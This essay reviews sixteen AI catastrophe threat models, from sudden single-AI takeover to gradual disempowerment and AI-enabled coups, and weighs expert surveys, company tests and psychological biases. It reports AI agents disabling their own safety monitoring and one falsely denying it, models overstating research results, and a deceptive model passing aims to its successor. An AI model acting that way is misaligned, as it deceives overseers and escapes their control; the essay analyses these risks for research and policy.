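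Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI (2021) is more a six-step argument than a story. The first step is the claim that it will become feasible to build capable AI systems that can plan. Later steps involve such systems seeking power, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, and permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith meant the argument to cover both fast and slow developments, and one AI system or many.

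In *AI 2027* (2025), a deceptive model passes its aims to its successor after its makers have seen evidence against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by contrast, has no plot and no single culprit. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance and job losses have already weakened society when a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

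In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues described an AI-enabled coup in which AI systems loyal to a small group replace the officials and soldiers who might have refused the group's orders. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an engineered pandemic that begins when a malicious person uses an AI tool to design, produce and release a pathogen.

Two models date from 2026. Boaz Barak's "hot mess" is a combination of several lesser crises. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes an abrupt upheaval that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, and which could happen before that AI exists. It works like a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. This model is the least complete of the sixteen because the paper does not trace the upheaval to a final catastrophe.

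A question mark in the table shows a doubtful coding.

| Model | Speed | Actors | Intent | Warning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage (2014) | Sudden | One | AI | No | A single system gets too far ahead for anyone to respond |
| You get what you measure (2019) | Gradual | Many | Nobody | Yes | Bad targets cause visible trouble long before people lose control |
| Influence-seeking systems (2019) | Sudden | Many | AI | Yes | Scandals come first, then a shock makes many systems fail |
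| Production web (2021) | Gradual | Many | Nobody | No | People understand the danger only once they depend on the machines |
| Flash economy (2021) | Sudden | Many | AI | No | Several systems take over within two years while life seems to improve |
| Power-seeking AI (2021) | Gradual? | Many | AI | Yes | Damage grows in total across systems before people lose power |
| Alex (2022) | Sudden | One | AI | No | Copies of one model behave well until control slips |
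| Sharp left turn (2022) | Sudden | One | AI | No | Skills jump and safeguards fail at the same time |
| Perfect storm (2024) | Gradual? | Many | Nobody | Yes | Years of visible damage make the final collapse possible |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Sudden | One | AI | Yes | The makers see signs of deception and carry on |
| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | Gradual | Many | Nobody | Yes? | Labour's falling share of income would show it |
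| AI-enabled coup (2025) | Sudden | One | People | No | Loyal machines don't leak the plan |
| Engineered pandemic (2025) | Sudden | One | People | No | The attacker works in secret |
| Automated drone war (2025) | Sudden | Many | People? | Yes | Smaller automated clashes come before the final war |
| Hot mess (2026) | Gradual | Many | Nobody | Yes | Several public crises add up |
| Social singularity (2026) | Sudden | Many | Nobody | Yes | Public fears and conflicts set off the upheaval |

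### Crowded and empty cells

Counting the models in each cell gives this grid.

| | AI, warning | AI, no warning | People, warning | People, no warning | Nobody, warning | Nobody, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, one actor | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden, many actors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradual, one actor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual, many actors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

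The models occupy 10 of the 24 cells. Models placed at random would fill about 12 on average, and would fill 10 or fewer 15% of the time. By this measure the models are only slightly clustered. Another measure is the number of pairs of models that share a cell, which is ten, compared with an average of five by chance.

The largest cell contains four models of a gradual catastrophe that many actors cause, nobody intends and people could see coming. The next largest contains three models of a sudden takeover by one AI without warning. These two scenarios are nearly opposites, and they correspond to Kasirzadeh's accumulative and decisive types. On this evidence, the literature favours two scenarios, and the gradual one developed largely as a reply to the sudden one. Writers who object to the sudden takeover tend to reverse all of its features at once, replacing one actor with many and a hostile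 AI with no culprit, when changing a single feature would have produced a less familiar scenario.

This may be why the row for a gradual catastrophe with one decisive actor is empty. For example, a government could use AI surveillance to make opposition a little harder each year, until no one could remove it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions this possibility in a sentence but doesn't develop it. Kokotajlo's story, in which a single AI pulls ahead without any sudden jump in ability, could fill another cell in this row, but the table leaves it out, along with five other older models. An empty cell in a table of sixteen models therefore doesn't prove that nobody has thought of the scenario.

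The same is true of other gaps. In another story by Critch and Tsimerman, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of the companies releases a pathogen against which it has vaccinated its staff. This story belongs under sudden catastrophes that one actor intends, with years of open conflict as a warning. A sudden failure could also start from one system without anyone intending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that failures may become correlated if essential institutions all depend on the same models or infrastructure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system could malfunction even if researchers knew how to give it the right goals.

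Gradual catastrophes that many people intend are missing too, and this gap may be a real weakness in the literature. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their accounts, every feedback makes matters worse. The paper argues that people would notice, organise and resist, and that others would organise against them. Resistance might stop the decline, which makes the gradual models less likely as written. But it might also turn the decline into a long conflict in which several sides use AI against one another, and none of the sixteen models covers such a conflict.

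### Before 2023 and since

Five of the eight scenarios in each half of the table are sudden. This is surprising, because several writers treat gradual catastrophe as a recent idea. But Christiano's first story and the production web, both in circulation by 2021, already have most of the features that distinguish the later accounts: no deliberate plot, no sudden jump in ability, and competition that wears down human control.

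Who intends the harm has changed much more. An AI does in six of the eight older models and in one of the newer ones, *AI 2027*. People do in none of the older models and three of the newer ones, and the number of models in which no one intends harm rises from two to four. Sudden takeovers by one or more AI systems fall from five models to one, while visible warnings rise from three models to six.

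Part of this shift comes from how the older models were chosen. Clarke and Martin compared only AI takeovers, and DeepMind set aside catastrophes that result mainly from human decisions, so a selection based on their lists was bound to contain no coups or terrorists. Researchers were writing about such dangers at the time, and Kasirzadeh cites work from 2018 on AI-assisted attacks. The newer half has the opposite bias, because it includes several models specifically for their different culprits. It also leaves out Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, which would raise the count of recent AI takeovers to two out of nine. The table is therefore good evidence that the newer literature contains a wider range of culprits than the two older reviews did, but weak evidence that writers have lost interest in hostile AI.

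### How easily the result changes

Four of the codings could reasonably go the other way, and changing any two of them can alter the result. Carlsmith says little about speed, so his model might count as sudden. The drone war might count as unintended, because the leaders in the story want to win a war, not to end humanity. Critch and Tsimerman call it intentional by analogy with a legal doctrine under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills many has murdered them all. With these two changes, the sixteen models occupy only eight cells. The chance of so few under a random scatter is below 1%, compared with 15% for the original ten cells, so the clustering goes from mild to pronounced.

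The other two doubtful codings affect which cell is the largest. In the perfect storm, the damage builds for years but the collapse is quick, so a coder who looks mainly at the collapse would call it sudden. In gradual disempowerment, a booming economy might hide the signs until it was too late, so it could be coded as having no visible warning. If both codings change, the largest cell shrinks from four models to two, and the cell for sudden takeover by a single AI without warning becomes the largest.

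Coders disagree even on the same text. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the competence involved in gradual loss of control as variable in its discussion but lists it as competent in its summary table. Two people coding the sixteen models separately would very likely differ on several, and a serious audit would report how often they did.

Dropping a dimension inevitably makes the clusters larger, but the two main ones remain. Dropping visible warning leaves 12 cells. Five models are then gradual catastrophes with many actors and no culprit, and four are sudden takeovers by one AI, so these two cells hold more than half of the total. Dropping intent instead leaves eight cells, and the same two groups have five models each. But the second group then includes the coup and the pandemic along with Alex, although a safeguard against a deceptive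 AI would do little to stop a general with an obedient one. Intent is therefore probably the most important dimension for a planner to keep.

Which models are included matters at least as much as how they are coded. Adding the four models from the DeepMind review that were omitted here, and counting each as a sudden takeover by one AI without warning, would put seven of the twenty models in that cell. But counting all variations by the same author as one model would make the cell smaller relative to the others.

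Literature reviews face the same problem on a larger scale. Stix and colleagues examined 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They kept only the 12 concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of these end in human extinction, more than in any other category, and the other eight in lesser disasters such as pandemics, war or the failure of critical infrastructure. This is some evidence that people who write about loss of control don't think only of extinction. But requiring a damage estimate affects which scenarios remain. The team acknowledges that the damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate, because everyone dies. It left out human disempowerment, which is hard to put aMonetary value on, because of its uncertain nature.

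Their chart also uses the same estimate of economic damage to place the 12 scenarios by both severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. All the points must therefore lie along a diagonal. A harm that is mild at first but very hard to stop, as gradual loss of control might be in its early years, could not appear in its proper place, however many examples the literature contained.

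Some papers leave out a whole class of threat models when they set their scope. Critch and Tsimerman exclude extinction through falling birth rates, partly because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems resist people, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. They assess only active loss of control by power-seeking AI, because they consider its consequences the most severe and the hardest to reverse. Each choice is defensible in a single paper. But a regulator who relies on Uuk and colleagues' review will find 19 studies rated for their bearing on power-seeking AI and none for passive loss of control, and may mistake this difference in coverage for evidence about the risks themselves.

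## Where attention and resources go

The table of sixteen threat models is a poor guide to effort because it counts each model once, although one may exist only as a blog post while another has occupied research teams for years. The ideal measure would be the money and working hours spent on each class of scenario. The published measurements are less direct and cover what experts expect, which risks appear in catalogues and laws, and what companies test for.

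### What experts expect

Many surveys ask AI researchers for one overall probability of disaster. In a large AI Impacts survey, for example, the median machine learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. That figure doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of a sudden takeover, a war or something slower.

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that each of five scenarios, or "other scenarios", was responsible. The five were a sudden takeover by a single AI ("Superintelligence"), two scenarios from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war between people that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse.

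The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were higher, at 15–18% for the five and 25% for the rest. Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the averages for the five were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, yet 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

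As a group, these researchers did not think sudden takeover was much more likely than the alternatives. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that it had nonetheless received "far more scrutiny than the others". If they were right, it received more than the roughly 15–18% of attention that the probability standard would have given it. But this was their impression of the literature, and they had not measured how much attention each scenario received.

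The threat models from before 2023 allow a rough comparison of attention with probability. They come from reviews of takeovers and misaligned AI, so they are best compared with the survey's three scenarios of that kind. "Superintelligence" had between 29% and 38% of those scenarios' combined average probability. Sudden takeover by a single AI accounts for three of the eight older models in the table, or 38%, which gives a ratio of attention to probability between 1.0 and 1.3. If the four single-system models that the table omits also count as sudden takeovers, the share rises to seven out of twelve and the ratio to between 1.6 and 2.0. The number of published stories about sudden takeover was therefore between one and two times what its probability would justify. Any larger imbalance must be in how much work went into each story.

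In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, rather than finding the scenario itself less plausible.

The results have other weaknesses. The scenarios overlap, and the definition of an AI catastrophe was very broad. It included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if people had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues admitted that respondents may not have read it that way and advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey is also more than six years old, which is a long time in this field.

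*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, out of 24, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

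If governments and companies take no new measures, the participants gave these average chances of a catastrophe:

| Risk | Chance by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

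These are the five risks with the highest average severity. The estimate for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the category closest to takeover, is about 17%. The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimates for the first two risks fall to 12% each, and the estimate for AI that pursues its own goals falls to 9%.

These numbers don't show whether experts see takeover as the main danger, because the categories don't correspond to the threat models. "Dangerous capabilities" includes a terrorist using an AI system, an AI system scheming against its makers, and a malfunction. No category separates a sudden takeover from a gradual one. The threshold for a catastrophe is also far below extinction, and a bad enough year of cybercrime might meet it. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold,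 about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% for the same period.

All participants in the same study also named the three risks that worried them most, a simpler question that comes closer to measuring attention. If they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The top risk concerns misuse and was named about twice as often as it would be by chance, which is a mild concentration.

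Saeri and colleagues warn that the estimates for security threats could be inflated because the thresholds for catastrophe are easier to imagine for these threats than for gradual social and economic change. Many participants volunteered for the study, and they estimated probabilities only for risks within their own expertise. People who specialise in a danger may well take it more seriously than others do.

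### What catalogues and laws mention

Researchers at MIT maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks taken from published lists and classifications. The database grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to over 1,700 in version 4, released in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

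Two domains appear in over 75% of the documents: the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and social, economic and environmental harm. The first covers AI that is unreliable or hard to interpret as well as AI that pursues its own goals, so its frequency doesn't show that the documents focus mainly on takeover. The second includes job losses, concentration of power and races between developers, which feature in most accounts of gradual catastrophe. At the level of domains, then, the catalogue doesn't support the claim that gradual dangers go unmentioned.

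The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. Only 7% of the documents, or about five, cover risks from many AI systems interacting. This is strikingly few, since most of the sixteen threat models involve many actors, and several depend on AI systems that trade or fight with one another.

Slattery and colleagues also coded who or what causes each risk. Their sources attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and they describe 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the remainder mixed or unclear. Both splits are close to even, and cause and intent are two of the properties that matter most for clustering. But the database doesn't record speed, so it can't show whether the risks are sudden or gradual.

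Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so their catalogue excludes documents about a single category of risk, as well as book chapters and commentaries. This rules out essays wholly about AI takeover, and much of the literature on existential risk consists of such essays. The catalogue is therefore weak evidence of what people choose to write about, though it is good evidence of what they include when they try to list everything.

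Laws and policies show a different pattern. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), announces a joint project with the MIT team. The project used a language model to match over 1,000 governance documents against the same list of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the documents most often cover security flaws in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often cover AI welfare, interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

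Neither AI that pursues its own goals nor dangerous capabilities is among the five most covered subjects in the governance documents. Most of what lawmakers write about AI seems to concern ordinary faults. This is hard to reconcile with a common complaint from critics of the field. Bareis and colleagues write that scenarios of hostile takeover and collapse are "increasingly shaping real-world policy discussions". They cite a 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction, and a Californian bill on catastrophic harms that the governor vetoed.

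Concentration of power is the clearest case of neglect in these figures. It ranks third in the table of expert estimates and second among experts' top concerns, yet it is one of the five subjects that governance documents cover least. Environmental harm is similarly neglected, although experts gave it a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level even with safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, because a document can mention a risk without addressing it, and a language model did the matching. Still, the gap between concern and coverage is too wide for small matching errors to explain.

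### What companies test for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with its AI Act. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Two of the four concern weapons and attacks. A takeover falls under loss of control, which in principle could also include a gradual decline.

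The code also lists "high velocity" among the properties that help to identify a systemic risk. There are good reasons to treat speed as grounds for attention in itself, but the criterion will tend to favour sudden scenarios over slower ones that are equally probable and equally bad. The list also includes harms that compound and harms that people can't reverse, which partly offsets this tendency because such harms may be slow.

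The companies' own lists are shorter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, describes three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the third as sudden loss of control. It finds that companies usually base their tests of dangerous capabilities on these three risks, and not on three other catastrophic risks it discusses: gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

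Companies use the tests to apply thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. For biological weapons this is fairly simple in principle. The company tests whether the model gives a novice substantial help and restricts access if it does. Companies that follow the industry consensus have no comparable threshold for gradual loss of control. Such a threshold would be hard to define, because a test of one model can't show how much firms and ministries have come to depend on AI.

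The same paper recommends capability tests where the harm comes from what a model can do, maps of how AI systems interact where the harm comes from many systems, and evaluation in real-world use for indirect effects, such as political unrest after mass unemployment. It also observes that risk management is less mature beyond the developers of the largest models. Those companies therefore have the best-developed tool, capability tests, which suit the risks they have chosen. It is unclear whether they chose those risks because they could test for them, but that would explain the pattern at least as well as a taste for dramatic stories.

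Research priorities may reinforce the pattern. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks approaches to research on AI reliability and security by multiplying ratings of their importance and tractability, each on a five-point scale. Six of the ten highest-ranked approaches involve better tests of dangerous capabilities, and the top one is forecasting capabilities. Some scores appear to rest on very few answers, such as the 19.1 out of 25 for tests of cyber capabilities, which seems to come from only four people. The specialists surveyed also ranked research on interactions between AI systems highly, although hardly any documents in the MIT catalogue mention such interactions.

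Under the survey's formula, a danger that nobody knows how to study gets a low score for tractability, however important it is. That is sensible for a funder with a fixed budget, but if everyone uses the same formula, the least understood dangers will remain so.

The table shows where each measurement finds a concentration.

| Measurement | What it counts | Main concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Probability of each scenario | None |
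| Saeri and colleagues | Experts' top three concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks, mildly |
| Slattery and colleagues | Documents that mention a risk | Two broad domains, neither specific to takeover |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Governance documents that cover a risk | Security flaws, privacy and other ordinary faults |
| EU code of practice | Risks singled out | Weapons and cyberattacks, two of four |
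| Company tests | Areas of consensus | Sudden harms, two of misuse and one of takeover |
| *Expert Survey* | Most promising research | Tests of dangerous capabilities |

No row shows attention concentrated on sudden takeover alone. The company tests come closest, and they fit the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that misuse and abrupt takeover together drive most of the work. The three tested risks would all unfold quickly. The charge of clustering is well supported if it means that companies prepare for sudden catastrophes and have little prepared for slow ones, but not if it means that the whole field is fixated on rogue AI.

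### What has happened so far

One way to judge these priorities is to compare them with events. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by browsing the web or running programs. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor.

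Two later cases are more relevant to takeover. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Misuse grew over the same months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the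 first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

Cyberattacks and AI systems that slip their controls are on both the companies' and the EU's lists, and both kinds of event have now happened on a small scale. This is limited evidence that the lists focus on the right risks, because incident records mostly capture distinct events such as breaches, which have a date, a victim and usually someone who reports them. These records would miss a ministry coming to rely on AI advice that its staff can no longer check, since nobody reports such a change and it may not happen on any particular day.

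Anyone who set priorities by counting incidents in the longer record would also work mainly on scams and biased software, and not at all on engineered pandemics. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists 283 incidents of malicious use, 261 of system failure, 219 of discrimination or toxic content and 109 of misinformation, as sorted by an automatic classifier. In another count, by the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of 426 malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

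That would be a mistake for planners concerned with catastrophe, because small incidents are a very poor guide to large ones. Suppose that the damage from AI incidents follows a power law, a pattern in which the share of incidents that are at least x times as large as the smallest is

x^(−α)

for some exponent α. Suppose also that someone knows the damage from 19 incidents and estimates α at 1. With so few cases, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.45. The share of incidents at least 100,000 times as large as the smallest would then be somewhere between one in 560 and one in 18 million. The same 19 incidents are compatible with a serious danger and with a negligible one.

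More data would narrow the range only if large and small incidents have the same causes. They might for cyberattacks, since a criminal who can disable one hospital may be able to disable fifty. But a takeover requires an AI system to do several things that a scammer's chatbot doesn't have to do, so data on a thousand more scams wouldn't help us judge whether an AI system could do them.

The OpenAI cases are better evidence, because evading oversight is a step in many takeover stories, but one step can only prove so much. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, and someone had given one of them a 50% chance and the whole sequence a 1% chance. Seeing that step happen raises their estimate for the sequence to 2%, and no higher unless it also changes their view of the other four steps. A lack of incidents would not be very reassuring either, because an AI system that successfully deceived its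 makers would not appear in their list of incidents.

### If AI research is soon automated

People who concentrate on sudden takeover can defend that focus better by arguing that fast scenarios are probable as well as vivid than by citing the incident record. In their view, AI may soon take over the work of improving AI, and progress that now takes years could then take months. Governments would have little time to react, and a faster catastrophe might happen before a slow decline could run its course.

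Recent forecasts have strengthened this argument. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), the group behind *AI 2027*, published new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave even odds that it would come before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

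How much attention sudden takeover deserves depends partly on whether AI is likely to automate AI research soon. Suppose, using invented figures, that takeover makes up 60% of the probability of catastrophe if this happens and 10% if it doesn't, and that catastrophe is equally likely either way. Someone who gives rapid automation a 35% chance should then assign takeover 27.5% of the total probability of catastrophe, and someone who gives it a 65% chance should assign 42.5%. If rapid automation also doubles the chance of catastrophe, these shares rise to 36% and 49%. With numbers like these, it would be reasonable for companies to devote one of their three areas of testing to sudden loss of control.

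Tests by the research group Epoch AI give some reason to expect slower automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. The test directly measures the ability that the forecast depends on, but it covers only one problem, and models improve so quickly that a failure in October is weak evidence about 2027.

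Other forecasters are only slightly more cautious. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) that the group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A disagreement of a year or so hardly affects the case for studying fast scenarios now. If either group is right, that case is strong, because researchers would have no time to begin once events were under way.

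It is harder to decide which fast scenarios to study. Automated research would make AI more capable, whoever controls it. That could help a hostile AI, but it could equally help a small group seize power or a terrorist build a weapon. Ten of the sixteen threat models are sudden, and an AI intends the harm in only six of those. Faster progress could also speed up the scenarios now classed as gradual. If AI outperforms experts at nearly everything by 2028, firms and governments will have a reason to replace people much sooner than in those scenarios.

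The forecasts are therefore a much better reason to focus on speed than on rogue AI in particular. They also make it more worrying that governance documents neglect power concentration. A group that gained control of automated research could pull ahead of everyone else within months, while the usual checks, such as elections, court cases and competition law, take years.

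## Whether vivid scenarios distort judgment

Forecasts of rapid AI progress give researchers a sound reason to study sudden catastrophes, but the charge of clustering includes a psychological claim that these scenarios attract research because they are vivid. People may judge a vivid scenario more probable than it is, remember and repeat it more, and pay less attention to other dangers as a result. Psychologists have tested all three effects, mostly on students and members of the public and mostly with topics other than AI.

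### What comes to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a mental shortcut they called availability, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The shortcut usually works, because common events are easier to recall, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students and members of a civic group were asked to estimate how many Americans died each year from various causes. Their average estimates were about 5,600 deaths from homicide and 1,500 from diabetes, but the true figures were about 19,000 and 39,000. Participants knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they tended to overrate dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and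 colleagues, 1978) found that people could not correct for these biases even when told to avoid them.

Imagining an AI catastrophe may be enough to make it seem more likely, even though nobody can recall one. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

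Detail can mislead people too. Each detail added to a story is one more thing that has to be true, so it can only lower the story's probability. If a story has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

A reader who finds every step of a scenario believable may conclude that the whole scenario will probably happen. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it.

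Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The more detailed scenario seemed more than three times as probable as one of its parts. A similar test with 245 students found a smaller effect. Their estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

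The size of the effect matters for an audit of AI scenarios. Suppose that sudden takeover accounts for 20% of the total probability of catastrophe. If vivid detail inflates its probability as much as in the Poland test, and does not change estimates for the alternatives, people will think its share is 46%. With inflation as small as in the flood test, they will think it is 26%. The first error could lead to a badly skewed research programme, while the second would hardly matter. The Poland test used a coarse scale, on which the next option above 0.1% was 0.5%, so the groups differed by about one step.

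The Poland result may mean that the invasion story improved the second group's judgment rather than distorted it. The two groups contained different people, so no forecaster gave contradictory answers. Someone who had not thought of an invasion might sensibly raise their estimate of a diplomatic break after reading about one. In that case, the first group made the mistake, by overlooking a way for the break to happen.

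This explanation does not work when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second number can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students made it larger. When the researchers asked other students how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%. It dropped to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. People who survey experts about AI could similarly ask in how many of 100 possible futures each catastrophe happens, although futures are harder to picture than men in a health survey.

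Another finding suggests the bias would favour takeover stories over gradual ones. In a test with 171 students, a suspect seemed more likely to have killed an employee when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, which gave him a motive. The hostile AI in a takeover story has a motive, but in most accounts of gradual loss of control nobody has one.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging probabilities from scenarios favours outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a disaster that could happen in ten independent ways, each with a probability of 4%, has about a 34% chance of happening. That is almost the same as the probability of the five-step story, but none of the ten ways would make a convincing story. Boaz Barak's "hot mess" and Critch's production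 web are disasters of this kind.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six specific branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw it with three of the six specific branches removed. They all estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they saw.

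People who saw a shortened tree should have counted the missing failures under "all other problems". The table, based on figures in *Facts vs. Fears*, shows how far they did so. The expected share is what people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and "other" combined.

| Participants | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
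| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, yet Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That is a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics made 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students only 16%, though these groups had just 16 mechanics and 29 students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people with more knowledge of a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully, so expertise seems to reduce this error without removing it.

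The participants may have trusted whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against the alternatives that the missing causes didn't come to mind (availability) and that people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about the categories sometimes made it worse.

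For AI, this experiment matters more than the one about Poland. A reader who suspects that a story is too persuasive can multiply the probabilities of its steps, but nothing prompts a reader to check for a scenario that is missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy for an incomplete list was to estimate a probability for "other", but students and mechanics got that estimate wrong. AI researchers faced the same task when Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked them about "other scenarios" in a 2020 survey. If they are like the mechanics, they would have given those scenarios a higher probability had the survey named them.

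A short list can also make the total danger look smaller. In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. So a field that considers too few scenarios could overrate those scenarios and still underrate the total risk.

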